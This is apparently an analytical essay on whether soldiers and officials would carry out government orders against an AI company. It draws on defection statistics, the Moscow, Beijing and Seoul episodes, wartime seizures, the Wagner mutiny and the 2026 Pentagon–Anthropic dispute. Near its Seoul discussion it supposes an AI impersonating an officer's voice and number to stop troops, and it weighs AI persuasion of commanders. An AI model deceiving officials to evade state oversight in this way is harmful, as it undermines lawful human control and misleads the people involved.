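Dworschak asked whether dividing the security forces into separate bodies makes defection more likely. Earlier studies by Marianne Dahl and Philipp Lutscher suggested that it often does. Rulers who fear a coup set up rival forces to watch each other, promote officers for loyalty and discourage joint training, all of which leaves soldiers resentful and badly prepared. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Dworschak argued that other countries divide their forces because the jobs differ. India, for example, needs conventional troops to face Pakistan and mobile units to fight insurgents. He called this differentiation and expected it to reduce defection, because soldiers who can handle an uprising are less likely to think they are on the losing side.

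His index of division is 2√j + Σs², where j is the number of ground forces and s is each force's share of total personnel. A country with a single force scores 2 + 1 = 3. A country with five forces, one with 68 per cent of the personnel and the others with 8 per cent each, scores 4.47 + 0.49, or about 5. The second term is larger when the forces differ more in size, since a small specialised unit next to a large army could hardly keep that army in check.

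Dworschak's statistical model estimates the probability that a defection occurs in a given campaign-year. It is multilevel, so each country has its own baseline risk, which accounts for unmeasured differences between countries. The model assumes that these baselines cluster around a common average, so the estimate for a country with only a year or two of data also draws on data from the others. The model is also Bayesian. Dworschak started with very weak assumptions about each effect and updated them with the data, which produced a range of plausible values and a probability for each. Where the risk of a coup is low, he found a 98 per cent probability that more division means less defection. Where the risk is high, there is an 83 per cent probability that the effect reverses, as Dahl's work would suggest.

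For an otherwise average country with a low coup risk, the predicted chance of a defection falls from 76 per cent at an index of 3 to 14 per cent at an index of 5. Each extra point on the index divides the estimated odds of a defection by about 4.4.

These predictions are less certain than their precision suggests. The 76 per cent is for a hypothetical country and is far above the 22 per cent observed in the data. The outcome is missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years, so the model estimates it. All the scores of 7 or more come from India, and the effect weakens slightly without that country. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because it stayed the same when Dworschak changed the measure of coup risk and added more controls.

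Money is the most consistent of several other predictors that appear in more than one study. Dworschak found fewer defections where military spending was higher, and Croissant argues that dictators fall when they fail to give the armed forces a large enough share of wealth and power. Eschenauer-Engler compared 24 non-violent uprisings between 1986 and 2011, coding each on five yes-or-no conditions and looking for combinations that went with repression. Militaries with material privileges repressed if they were also internally united, or if they both recruited key personnel along ethnic or religious lines and used conscripts. A lack of material privileges was enough on its own to produce refusal. Five conditions allow 32 possible combinations, more than the number of cases, so recoding one or two uprisings could change which combinations go with repression.

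Military unity is the other recurring predictor, since Croissant also lists factions among his four main causes. Neu's results suggest that a ruler's methods of control affect the form disloyalty takes. Armies were more likely to attempt a coup against dictators who had replaced their military supporters with civilian parties. Where the dictator had taken personal control of the security services, armies were more likely to defect, because they were too divided and too closely watched to seize power.

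On other predictors the studies disagree:

- **Division of forces.** Dahl found that counterbalancing increases defection. Lutscher found that a medium amount reduces it while very little or a great deal increases it, and for Dworschak the effect depends on the purpose.
- **Conscription.** Some scholars think it restrained the Tunisian army in 2011, because conscripts resemble the crowd. Yet it appears in one of Eschenauer-Engler's two routes to repression. Koehler and Albrecht found conscript armies behind 71 per cent of coups during uprisings and 52 per cent of other coups.
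- **Foreign support.** Dworschak's model puts the odds of defection about four times higher when the opposition has outside backing. Eschenauer-Engler left foreign influences out, on the ground that earlier research had found them less important than domestic ones.
- **Past abuses.** Croissant counts earlier human rights violations by military leaders among his four causes, but a history of domestic repression is in neither of Eschenauer-Engler's routes.
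- **Violence.** Croissant says that armies usually answer armed struggle with repression, while Dworschak's estimates link violent campaigns to more defection. His result is puzzling, partly because only 22 per cent of his campaign-years count as violent, a low share for a period with so many civil wars.

### How few soldiers a coup can need

Coups often succeed with a small part of the army while the rest stands by. In 1966, about 600 soldiers from a northern garrison set out for Ghana's capital to overthrow Kwame Nkrumah, and his government fell. The deputy commander of Burkina Faso's presidential guard took power in 2014, bypassing the country's top generals, and in Niger in 2023 the commander of the presidential guard overthrew the president. In Madagascar in October 2025, one elite unit sided with protesters and forced the president to flee. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military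 Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted*, the same unit had helped bring him to power in 2009.

These cases support the sceptic. If a few hundred soldiers can bring down a government while thousands of others do nothing, a few hundred should also be able to close a data centre.

But soldiers in the same cases readily stood aside. Most of those armies had the means and the duty to stop the plotters, but they waited to see who would win. Even loyal forces can be slow. After Japan's emperor ordered the suppression of the 1936 revolt, in which junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers, loyal forces took three days to end it because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo. An AI company protected only by guards at its gates could not count on that kind of reluctance.

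Presidential guards are also a special case because they are already inside the palace and can seize power before anyone else can respond. An infantry company driving to a rural data centre would not have the same advantage of surprise, though it would hardly need it if nobody there intended to fight.

### From dictators and crowds to a company

The orders in these datasets are a skewed sample, because rulers who expect their soldiers to refuse often don't give the order, as Dragu and Lupu's model predicts. Generals also avoid deployments that might split their troops. Suppose rulers consider sending in the army in 100 crises. In 40, they can tell that the soldiers would refuse, so they back down. They give the order in the other 60, and the soldiers refuse in 15. The refusal rate among orders given is 25 per cent, but it would have been 55 per cent if rulers had given the order in every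 crisis.

The data are also biased in the other direction. An uprising is counted only if it grows large enough to threaten the government, and people are more willing to join one when they think the army is wavering. Koehler and Albrecht acknowledge a version of this problem, since they can observe coups during uprisings only in countries that had an uprising. Nobody compiles a list of the routine orders that soldiers and police carry out every day. Including them would probably bring the refusal rate close to zero.

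An order against an AI company would start out much more like a routine order than like a dictator's last attempt to keep power, so the Heidelberg figure of 21 refusals or coups in 40 cases is far too high as an estimate of the risk. The first bias still matters, though, because a president who suspected that the generals would refuse might only sue the company. The company would then have gained something without any soldier disobeying, and datasets of this kind would not record it.

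Established democracies barely feature in the evidence. The Heidelberg team and Koehler and Albrecht exclude democracies by design. Coups happen mostly in poor countries, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts 22 of 29 coups and attempts from 2010 onwards in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Dworschak's sample includes some democracies, and he finds that defection was less common in richer and more democratic countries. A country ten points higher on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the harshest autocracies to +10 for full democracies, had roughly half the odds of defection. The United States is rich, democratic and at low risk of a coup, with well-funded and specialised forces, so everything in the model suggests that those forces would stay loyal. However, the model describes how forces behave towards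 popular movements, and none of the campaigns was a dispute with a technology company.

Most of the predictors also change slowly. Nobody can change an army's pay, recruitment or number of branches during a two-week standoff, but propaganda might work faster on its unity and on soldiers' beliefs about who will win. The Council on Foreign Relations already advises US officials to treat information as a battlefield during a coup, and warns of falsehoods that AI helps to spread. But the statistics don't measure how much such messages matter. Researchers code structure and spending because records of them exist, usually once a year, and those records wouldn't include a rumour that kept a colonel in barracks until the afternoon.

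## Close studies of soldiers who hesitated or refused

Researchers rely on memoirs, interviews and trial records to learn why a particular officer held troops back, and these are detailed for only a few episodes. In Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024, soldiers took up positions around a parliament but never cleared it. In Beijing in 1989 and Moscow in 1993, soldiers obeyed after a delay and killed many people. Studying only cases like the first two would make refusal seem normal.

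### Moscow in 1991 and 1993

On 19 August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that it had taken over. It was actually holding him at his holiday house in Crimea. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered about 4,000 soldiers and several hundred tanks into Moscow, and the soldiers obeyed. Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election two months earlier, was in the republic's parliament building, the White House. He declared the committee's orders illegal and told soldiers to ignore them. Tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect him.

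The next day, generals and KGB officers planned an assault for about three in the morning. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops would clear a way through the crowd, and the KGB's Alpha unit would break in. Officers who inspected the site warned that many civilians would die. By their own later accounts, the commanders spent the night telephoning one another. Pavel Grachev, who led the airborne troops, and Boris Gromov, the deputy interior minister, each let the other know that his forces would stay out, and Alpha's officers also decided not to attack. Alpha could hardly have reached the doors without the other troops, so once each commander doubted that the others would act, none had much reason to go ahead. After about half a day of this, the defence ministry's leaders decided on the morning of 21 August to pull the army out of the city.

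Holding back helped some commanders' careers. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander who had urged Yazov to withdraw, became Soviet defence minister within days, and Grachev became Russia's the following year. That is one reason to be careful with their accounts. Another is that they gave them after the coup had failed, when everyone involved wanted to be seen as having refused. Alpha's commander and his subordinates disagreed about who had refused first, and Yazov and the KGB chief denied ever giving a final order to attack. If those denials were true, some of what looks like disobedience was indecision among the coup's leaders.

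Two years later, Yeltsin was giving the orders. He had dissolved the parliament by decree, the Constitutional Court had ruled against him, and the parliament had sworn in his vice-president as acting president. On 3 October 1993, armed supporters of the parliament attacked Moscow's television centre. Yeltsin called in the army, but the promised troops did not arrive, and in the small hours he drove to the defence ministry to find out why. According to Yeltsin's memoirs, Grachev was willing to act but wanted a written order. Yeltsin sent him one. That morning tanks shelled the White House, and the official death toll for the two days was nearly 150. Alpha's officers balked again, but after some hours they went in and negotiated the surrender of those inside.

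Grachev and Alpha held back from the same building twice, and the second time the delay lasted only a night. Several things had changed by then, including how violent the other side was, so it is hard to say how much Yeltsin's signature mattered. But a written order moved the responsibility from Grachev to Yeltsin, and Grachev evidently thought that was worth waiting for.

### Beijing in 1989

Bou Nassif's *Endgames*, a study of how Arab armies responded to the 2011 uprisings, cites Beijing in 1989 as proof that protesters can lose if the army does not defect, even with a divided ruling elite, sympathetic media and huge numbers on their side. Yet the army in Beijing did not obey at once.

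On 18 May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian received a spoken order to take the 38th Group Army into Beijing. He refused to lead it, and the army went without him. A court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. When the first columns reached the suburbs on the night of 19 May, residents surrounded the trucks, brought the soldiers food and argued with them. The troops had no orders to shoot their way through, and after a few days their commanders pulled them back.

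Over the next ten days or so, China's leaders brought in more units from across the country, perhaps 200,000 soldiers in all, and drilled them in the official account of the protests. On the night of 3 June the troops advanced again, this time with orders to reach the square whatever stood in their way. They fired into the crowds and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The 38th was among the units that did most of the shooting.

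This is the most discouraging of the four episodes for anyone who hopes to stop an army by talking to its soldiers. The residents of Beijing talked directly with the troops for days, in the soldiers' own language and with obvious sincerity, and it worked for about two weeks. The government then moved the soldiers away from the residents, told them something else and sent them back.

### Seoul in 2024

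South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so he needed to stop its members from meeting. They voted to end it at 01:02, so his forces had two hours and 35 minutes to stop them.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several people who used up some of that time. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over the capital, refused three times to approve the special forces' helicopter flights because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. The helicopters landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that a search requires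 a specific criminal allegation. The 1st Corps sent no troops after its own legal director advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, though other corps did send troops.

The best-documented and most disputed case is that of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded a security group in the capital's defence force. *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reconstructs his actions almost minute by minute from interview records and court testimony. At 21:48, before the declaration, his superior, Lee Jin-woo, told him to get ready to assemble his troops, and at 22:05 added that he should treat it as a surprise exercise. Cho says he believed this. After the declaration, he sent his soldiers to the Assembly as ordered.

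Between 00:32 and 00:36, Yoon telephoned Lee three times and told him to have the lawmakers carried out, four soldiers to each. At about 00:42, Lee ordered Cho to enter the main building and drag the lawmakers out. Cho said he understood. About a minute later he called back and asked Lee to reconsider, arguing that his unit could not do this alone and that Lee should speak to the special forces commander. He did not pass the order on to the 15 of his soldiers already in the grounds. The Assembly voted 20 minutes after Lee's order. Cho later told prosecutors that he had felt the order was wrong even though he did not know the law, but the objection he raised with his commander that night was a practical one.

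Cho became famous for telling his reinforcements not to cross Seogang Bridge on the way to the Assembly. Won treats this as an act of resistance, but the officer leading those 50 soldiers said that he reached the bridge at 01:04 and that Cho called him at about 01:20, after the vote was over. Cho had delayed one task, but he testified that he passed on a revised order from Lee with the same purpose, to open a path through the people at the entrance so that the special forces could bring lawmakers out.

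The special forces did not fully carry out their orders either. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said that Yoon had told him on a secure line to drag out the people inside (The Korea Times, 2025). Asiae's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reports that Lee, one of Kwak's brigade commanders, told the Assembly that Kwak passed this on between 00:50 and 01:00 and added that the troops could cut the electricity if necessary. Officers at the scene then reported that they could not proceed, and Kwak stopped them (The Korea Times, 2024). Asiae's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee* reports that Kwak admitted he did not tell the president.

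The police were more obedient. 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, a report of a judgment against five of the commanders, describes how officers checked the text of the martial law decree and then shut everyone, including lawmakers, out of the Assembly. As in Moscow in 1993, a document seems to have settled some people's doubts. Newsday reported that the national police chief ignored an order to arrest lawmakers, but that the Constitutional Court still removed him for carrying out other orders he knew were unlawful.

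The courts have since given long prison sentences to those who went along. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, which he has appealed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists terms of nine to 18 years for the five commanders, including 15 for Lee Jin-woo. Lower in the chain of command, the colonel who led a special forces unit at the Assembly got 12 years and Lee Sang-hyun got 10, according to 윤 (2026), in *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*. The judges in Lee Jin-woo's case accepted that his troops had used no direct force, but said this was because field commanders and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted.

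Cho received a medal in September 2025. The first special counsel chose not to prosecute him because he had eventually refused an illegal order. A second special counsel indicted him for the same conduct in August 2026, charging him with taking part in an insurrection. Asiae's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports the prosecutors' view that he knew there was no terrorist threat, sent troops anyway and did not withdraw them immediately when he received Lee's order. His trial began in November.

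| Episode | Who held back | For how long | What ended the delay | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 1989 | An army commander, and columns that crowds had blocked | About two weeks | Reinforcements and an order to use force | The commander went to prison for five years |
| Moscow, 1991 | Commanders of paratroopers, interior troops and Alpha | About half a day | The defence ministry withdrew the army | Some won promotion |
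| Moscow, 1993 | The defence minister, then Alpha | A night, plus some hours for Alpha | A written order | The minister kept his post |
| Seoul, 2024 | The airspace controller | 40 minutes | The helicopters got through | Public praise |
| Seoul, 2024 | Colonel Cho | 20 minutes | The Assembly's vote | A medal, then an indictment |

The Korean record is more reliable on when events happened than on why officers acted as they did. Telephone calls and votes leave records, but officers explained their motives only when they faced possible prison sentences. Lee Jin-woo did not confirm Yoon's order in court until May 2025, according to Asiae's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*. The former defence minister claimed that he had told commanders to remove *yowon* (commandos) from the building, not *euiwon* (lawmakers). Kwak, who says he halted the operation, received the lightest of the five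 sentences because he confessed early and helped investigators, but the judges thought he had played the leading role in trying to prevent the vote.

One officer who had overheard Yoon's calls to Lee was unusually frank that he at first believed the president was acting within the law, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. He felt betrayed only later, when one of Yoon's lawyers denied everything. Other witnesses may also have changed their minds later, but said it happened on the night itself.

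### Why armies refuse

*Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) compared ten uprisings between 2000 and 2011 in which crowds of at least 100,000 demanded a president's removal and the president ordered the army to suppress them. The armies of Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt stayed in barracks, while those of Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain obeyed.

They coded each army on five possible causes of disobedience. All seven armies that refused thought the mission was not a proper job for soldiers, and all were at least partly dissatisfied with their pay or equipment. In Argentina and Georgia, soldiers had taken second jobs. All but Argentina's army put their duty to the people above their duty to the government. In four countries the mission had no legal basis, and in three the services were so divided that loyal units feared a fight with other units.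 None of the five causes was present in Bolivia, Iran or Bahrain. Bolivia's military budget, for example, had been growing steadily, and the law allowed its president to call on the army to restore order.

The split between the two groups is suspiciously clean. Dislike of the mission alone would sort all ten cases correctly, and with so few cases there is no way to tell which cause mattered. Some of the evidence is also hard to separate from the outcome. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors take the Egyptian high command's promise not to use force against "the Egyptian people" as a sign that it identified with the public, but with that promise the high command was also announcing that it would not obey.

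Soldiers' options and loyalties can differ by rank. Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl, in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), distinguish soldiers who leave, soldiers who turn against the regime and soldiers who keep serving it, and they analyse senior officers separately from their subordinates. A private who objects can run away, but it takes an officer to hold back a whole unit. Bou Nassif adds that the way a ruler secures loyalty affects where an army splits. If the ruler pays only the generals, their juniors may not share their loyalty, whereas a ruler who recruits from a favoured ethnic or religious group can usually count on every rank. Colonel Cho is hard to place in the three categories because he neither left nor openly resisted, but was not fully loyal for 20 minutes.

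Taylor's *Politics and the Russian Army* describes another situation, one that does not depend on soldiers' grievances. In what he calls military arbitration, more than one person or group claims legitimate power, and the army has to decide whose orders to obey. His examples include Ecuador in February 1997, when three politicians claimed the presidency. Officers in this position have not chosen to enter politics, but even a decision to stay in barracks has consequences.

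Arbitration describes three of the four episodes well. In 1991 Yeltsin was an elected president issuing his own decrees, in 1993 the parliament had a court ruling and an acting president on its side, and in Seoul the Assembly had the constitutional power to cancel the order. In the fourth, the Beijing students had sympathisers in the leadership but no institution that could tell the army to stop. Hesitation defeated an order only where another part of the state opposed that order, though four episodes cannot prove a rule.

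### An AI company as the target

Most of the causes Pion-Berlin and his co-authors identify would be weak or missing if an American president sent troops to a data centre. American soldiers have nothing like the grievances of the Argentine army, which had put up with 17 years of decline. They would also have little reason to see a technology company as "the people" unless much of the public took its side.

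American officers might well dislike being sent against an AI company, since they train mainly to fight foreign enemies and many resent domestic deployments. Dislike of the mission was the most consistent cause in the seven refusals. But Ecuador's army had been fighting crime and drug trafficking at home for years and still refused to repress unarmed citizens. Its refusal supports the distinction between policing a crowd and guarding a server hall.

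Illegality is the cause of hesitation or refusal most likely to be present in a move against an AI company. The lawyers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to an order to seize servers, and their argument would apply directly to a raid on an AI company without a warrant. A government could easily answer that argument by getting a warrant. A serious split within the armed forces would probably require arbitration in Taylor's sense, which a company with no claim to rule could not create without a court or Congress on its side.

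The stage at which soldiers stopped obeying matters even more. In Moscow in 1991 they drove their tanks into the city, and in Seoul most units went to the Assembly, but they balked at the last step, which was to shoot civilians or use force against lawmakers. An order against an AI company might not require anything comparable. A government could also tell the unit it was on an exercise, as Lee Jin-woo did, so that nobody had time to form doubts on the way.

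However, some of the people who slowed the Korean operation never faced a crowd or a lawmaker. Kim Moon-sang was applying an ordinary rule about flights, and the legal officers were giving legal advice, which was their job. An order against a company would pass through many people in similar jobs. They could delay it by asking what it was for, even if they had no courage or sympathy for the company.

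A short delay would help a company less than it helped the Korean Assembly, though. The Assembly was about to use its power to end the operation and needed only 20 minutes, while a judge would need hours or days to hear a company's case.

None of these episodes involved AI, but they show whose persuasion had some effect. In Beijing, people stood in front of the trucks, and it is hard to separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of their blocking the way. In Moscow, the persuasion came largely from fellow commanders whom the listener knew and could hold to their word. An AI system could not block a road, and a colonel would have less reason to believe its claims about what the other colonels intended.

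Impersonation might have worked better, at least in Seoul. The decisive instructions that night went by telephone from the president to a general, from the general to Colonel Cho, and from Cho to the officer at the bridge, who waited because Cho told him to. Someone who could imitate Cho's voice and call from his number might have stopped the same 50 soldiers before they reached the bridge, though probably only until one of them called Cho back.

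## How soldiers and officials acted when ordered against companies

Large companies almost always give in before the state uses force, so soldiers and officials have rarely had to coerce one. In the two best-known American cases, both from wartime, no soldier or official is known to have refused orders.

### Two wartime seizures

In 1944 Sewell Avery, chairman of the national retail and catalogue company Montgomery Ward, defied an order from the government's War Labor Board to extend a union contract. Franklin Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago premises. On 26 April Avery refused to hand them over, so the officials called in a few dozen soldiers. The next day the attorney general, Francis Biddle, found Avery back in his office, asked him again to cooperate and then told the soldiers to remove him. Two of them carried him out to the street.

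The soldiers had good reason to think their orders were lawful, because the attorney general was in the room. The War Department was more reluctant, because it thought a retailer had too little to do with the war to justify using the army. This helps explain why Roosevelt first gave the job to the Commerce Department. In December he gave it to the army anyway, and the army seized Ward's properties in several cities. A federal judge ruled a month later that the seizure was unlawful but let the army stay during the appeal, which the government won.

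The army had most trouble with Avery's managers, who gave it little help with the firm's records and money. Removing the chairman took minutes, but running the business against its managers' wishes was hard throughout the seizure. A government would face the same difficulty if it wanted to keep an AI company's models running, but not if it only wanted to close a data centre.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer carried out the order without soldiers, appointing the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government. They did so under protest while their lawyers went to court.

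Sawyer disliked the assignment. The union expected him to raise wages, but he was slow to act, and the Supreme Court then barred any change until it had ruled. He could defend the wage delay as caution, but keeping the mills was harder to explain that way. A district judge ruled against the seizure after three weeks, an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure began, and Truman told Sawyer to return the mills that same day.

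### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner Group was a Russian private military company with tanks, air defences and thousands of fighters. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had been feuding with the defence ministry, which wanted his men to sign contracts with it. On the evening of 23 June 2023 he accused the ministry of bombing his camps and announced a "march for justice". By the next morning his fighters held the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving north towards Moscow. Prigozhin claimed it came within 200 kilometres of the capital. It turned back that evening after he made a deal through the president of Belarus.

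Russian forces responded very unevenly:

- **Air crews** did most of the fighting. Helicopters attacked the column, and Wagner shot down about half a dozen of them along with a command aircraft, killing more than ten airmen.
- **The National Guard** gathered around Moscow. Its head, Viktor Zolotov, said afterwards that he had concentrated his forces there because Wagner would have cut through a thinner line like butter.
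- **Chechen troops** set out for Rostov but did not engage Wagner before the deal.
- **Border guards, police and army staff** in the south mostly let Wagner through. A deputy defence minister and a deputy head of military intelligence sat and talked with Prigozhin in the captured headquarters. When he said that he wanted the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, the intelligence general answered with a smile that he could have them.

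The reasons so many stood aside are much less certain. Most of Russia's combat troops were in Ukraine, which left few units along the road able to stop a column with tanks. Some soldiers had fought beside Wagner at Bakhmut and probably shared its contempt for the ministry. A month later, The Washington Post, citing European security officials, reported that local commanders had received no clear orders for hours and had to decide for themselves. Vladimir Putin gave a more flattering explanation, saying he had ordered his forces to avoid large-scale bloodshed. If that is true, some of the troops who seemed to hesitate were following orders.

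Hardly any Russian unit joined the mutiny. Officers waited to see who would win, much as Singh's theory of coups would predict, and this left the road open to Prigozhin for most of a day. But he lost his army within weeks and died in a plane crash two months after the march. Wagner is a poor stand-in for an AI company because it could shoot back, so border guards who let its tanks past may have done so out of fear, whatever they thought of Prigozhin.

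### The orders against Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic is the closest case so far because the target was an AI company, and it is well documented. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

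The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential.

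Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

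The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum giving the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lin dates the memorandum to 5 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March and quotes an instruction to finish "as soon as practical" within that limit.

Nobody sent marshals or soldiers to Anthropic, and the company fought the removal only by suing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Contracting officials and computer administrators carried out the order, and most of them only had to switch off a product that their own agency was using. This was one of the mildest orders a government can give against a company. We can learn a good deal from their behaviour about how officials treat a sudden and legally doubtful instruction, but little about whether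 a captain would occupy a data centre.

### How fast the agencies complied

Trump gave the order on a Friday afternoon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists what agencies did next, based on their own alerts and internal messages.

| Agency | Early step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI platform | Friday 27 February |
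| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Friday 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model | Saturday 28 February |
| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use, and removed the models by the end of the week | Monday 2 March |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access "until further guidance" | Tuesday 3 March |
| Pentagon | Ordered removal within 180 days | Thursday 5 March |

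State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered their staff to stop using the company's products, most of them within hours. Five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, had taken steps that she did not consider final. Her distinction was a legal one, and most of the five had cut off access just as quickly, though some officials there may have wanted to be able to reverse the decision. Some other agencies that Anthropic had sued took no relevant action, possibly because they weren't using Claude.

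Civilian officials could easily have claimed more time. The order allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like" the Pentagon, and a department that wanted to delay could have argued that this included it. Instead, officials cut access before anyone had produced a legal finding against the company. They had little reason to delay, since they could use other companies' models and losing a chatbot for a few weeks would do most of them no serious harm. The order was also a public post by the president, so every official knew that all the others had seen it.

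Private companies also acted quickly, although Lin later held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Before that ruling, contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, many with a view to ending it, and one Anthropic partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. Cloud providers or a power company might well comply just as quickly with an order to act against an AI company, at least until their lawyers had reviewed it.

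### Who went on using the models

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes. On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the designation under one of the statutes. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it complied with her injunction for more than five months.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude, while civilian agencies were free to use it again. Nearly all of the government's remaining use of Claude in April had a lawful explanation, though without that context it might have looked like widespread disobedience.

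| Continued use | Why it continued | Sign of foot-dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, March to August | The phase-out and the 180-day limit | No, unless a unit could have finished sooner |
| Civilian agencies after 26 March | Lin's injunction | No |
| National Security Agency, around April | Unclear, but senior officials were then encouraging such work | Probably not |
| Pentagon, September to about early October | It missed its own deadline | Possibly |

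The National Security Agency (NSA) is the oddest case because it belongs to the Pentagon. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA and NASA began deploying it around the time the White House budget office was drawing up rules for agencies to use it. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April and discussed working together. NSA staff would have been installing a banned company's newest product while the president's own office seemed to want it. This looks more like a government pursuing two policies at once than like subordinates defying policy.

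The same ambivalence had appeared at the top of the Pentagon in March. On the day Anthropic was formally designated, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin treated the email as evidence that the designation was a pretext for punishing the company for its public criticism. The talks also gave anyone below Michael who knew of them a reason not to rush.

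Civilian agencies were slower to take Claude back than they had been to drop it. Officials had blocked it within hours of a social media post. In June, more than two months after the injunction removed the legal obstacle, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were clamouring for the company's new model, but that the White House, having lost in court, was giving them no guidance. The officials evidently wanted more than a judge's permission before adopting the model.

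### The late removal

In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools then used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

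The 180 days, counted from 5 March, ended on 1 September. Ten days later, the Pentagon still had classified work on Anthropic's models and expected to move the last of it by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using the models. If the move finished around then, it was about five weeks late.

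It is unclear whether the delay was foot-dragging. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) describes it as unexplained. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), from the South Korean news site 아이뉴스24, relays the BBC's reporting and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Maven, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. That explanation is plausible, and officials discussed the new date openly, which people who are secretly stalling would be unlikely to do. But the record would look the same if a technician who liked Claude had worked a little slowly.

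### What the courts decided

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it due process, and she granted a permanent injunction. A week later Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted Michael insisting that the label still applied at the Pentagon and across the defence industry. His claim was well founded for the Pentagon's own systems, because the other designation was still in force, even though it sounded like defiance of the court. It was more doubtful for the whole defence industry, since Lin had just ruled against Hegseth's attempt to make contractors cut every tie with Anthropic. Elsewhere in the government the tone was much friendlier. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon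 battle continues* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary had described the company and Trump as "in tune".

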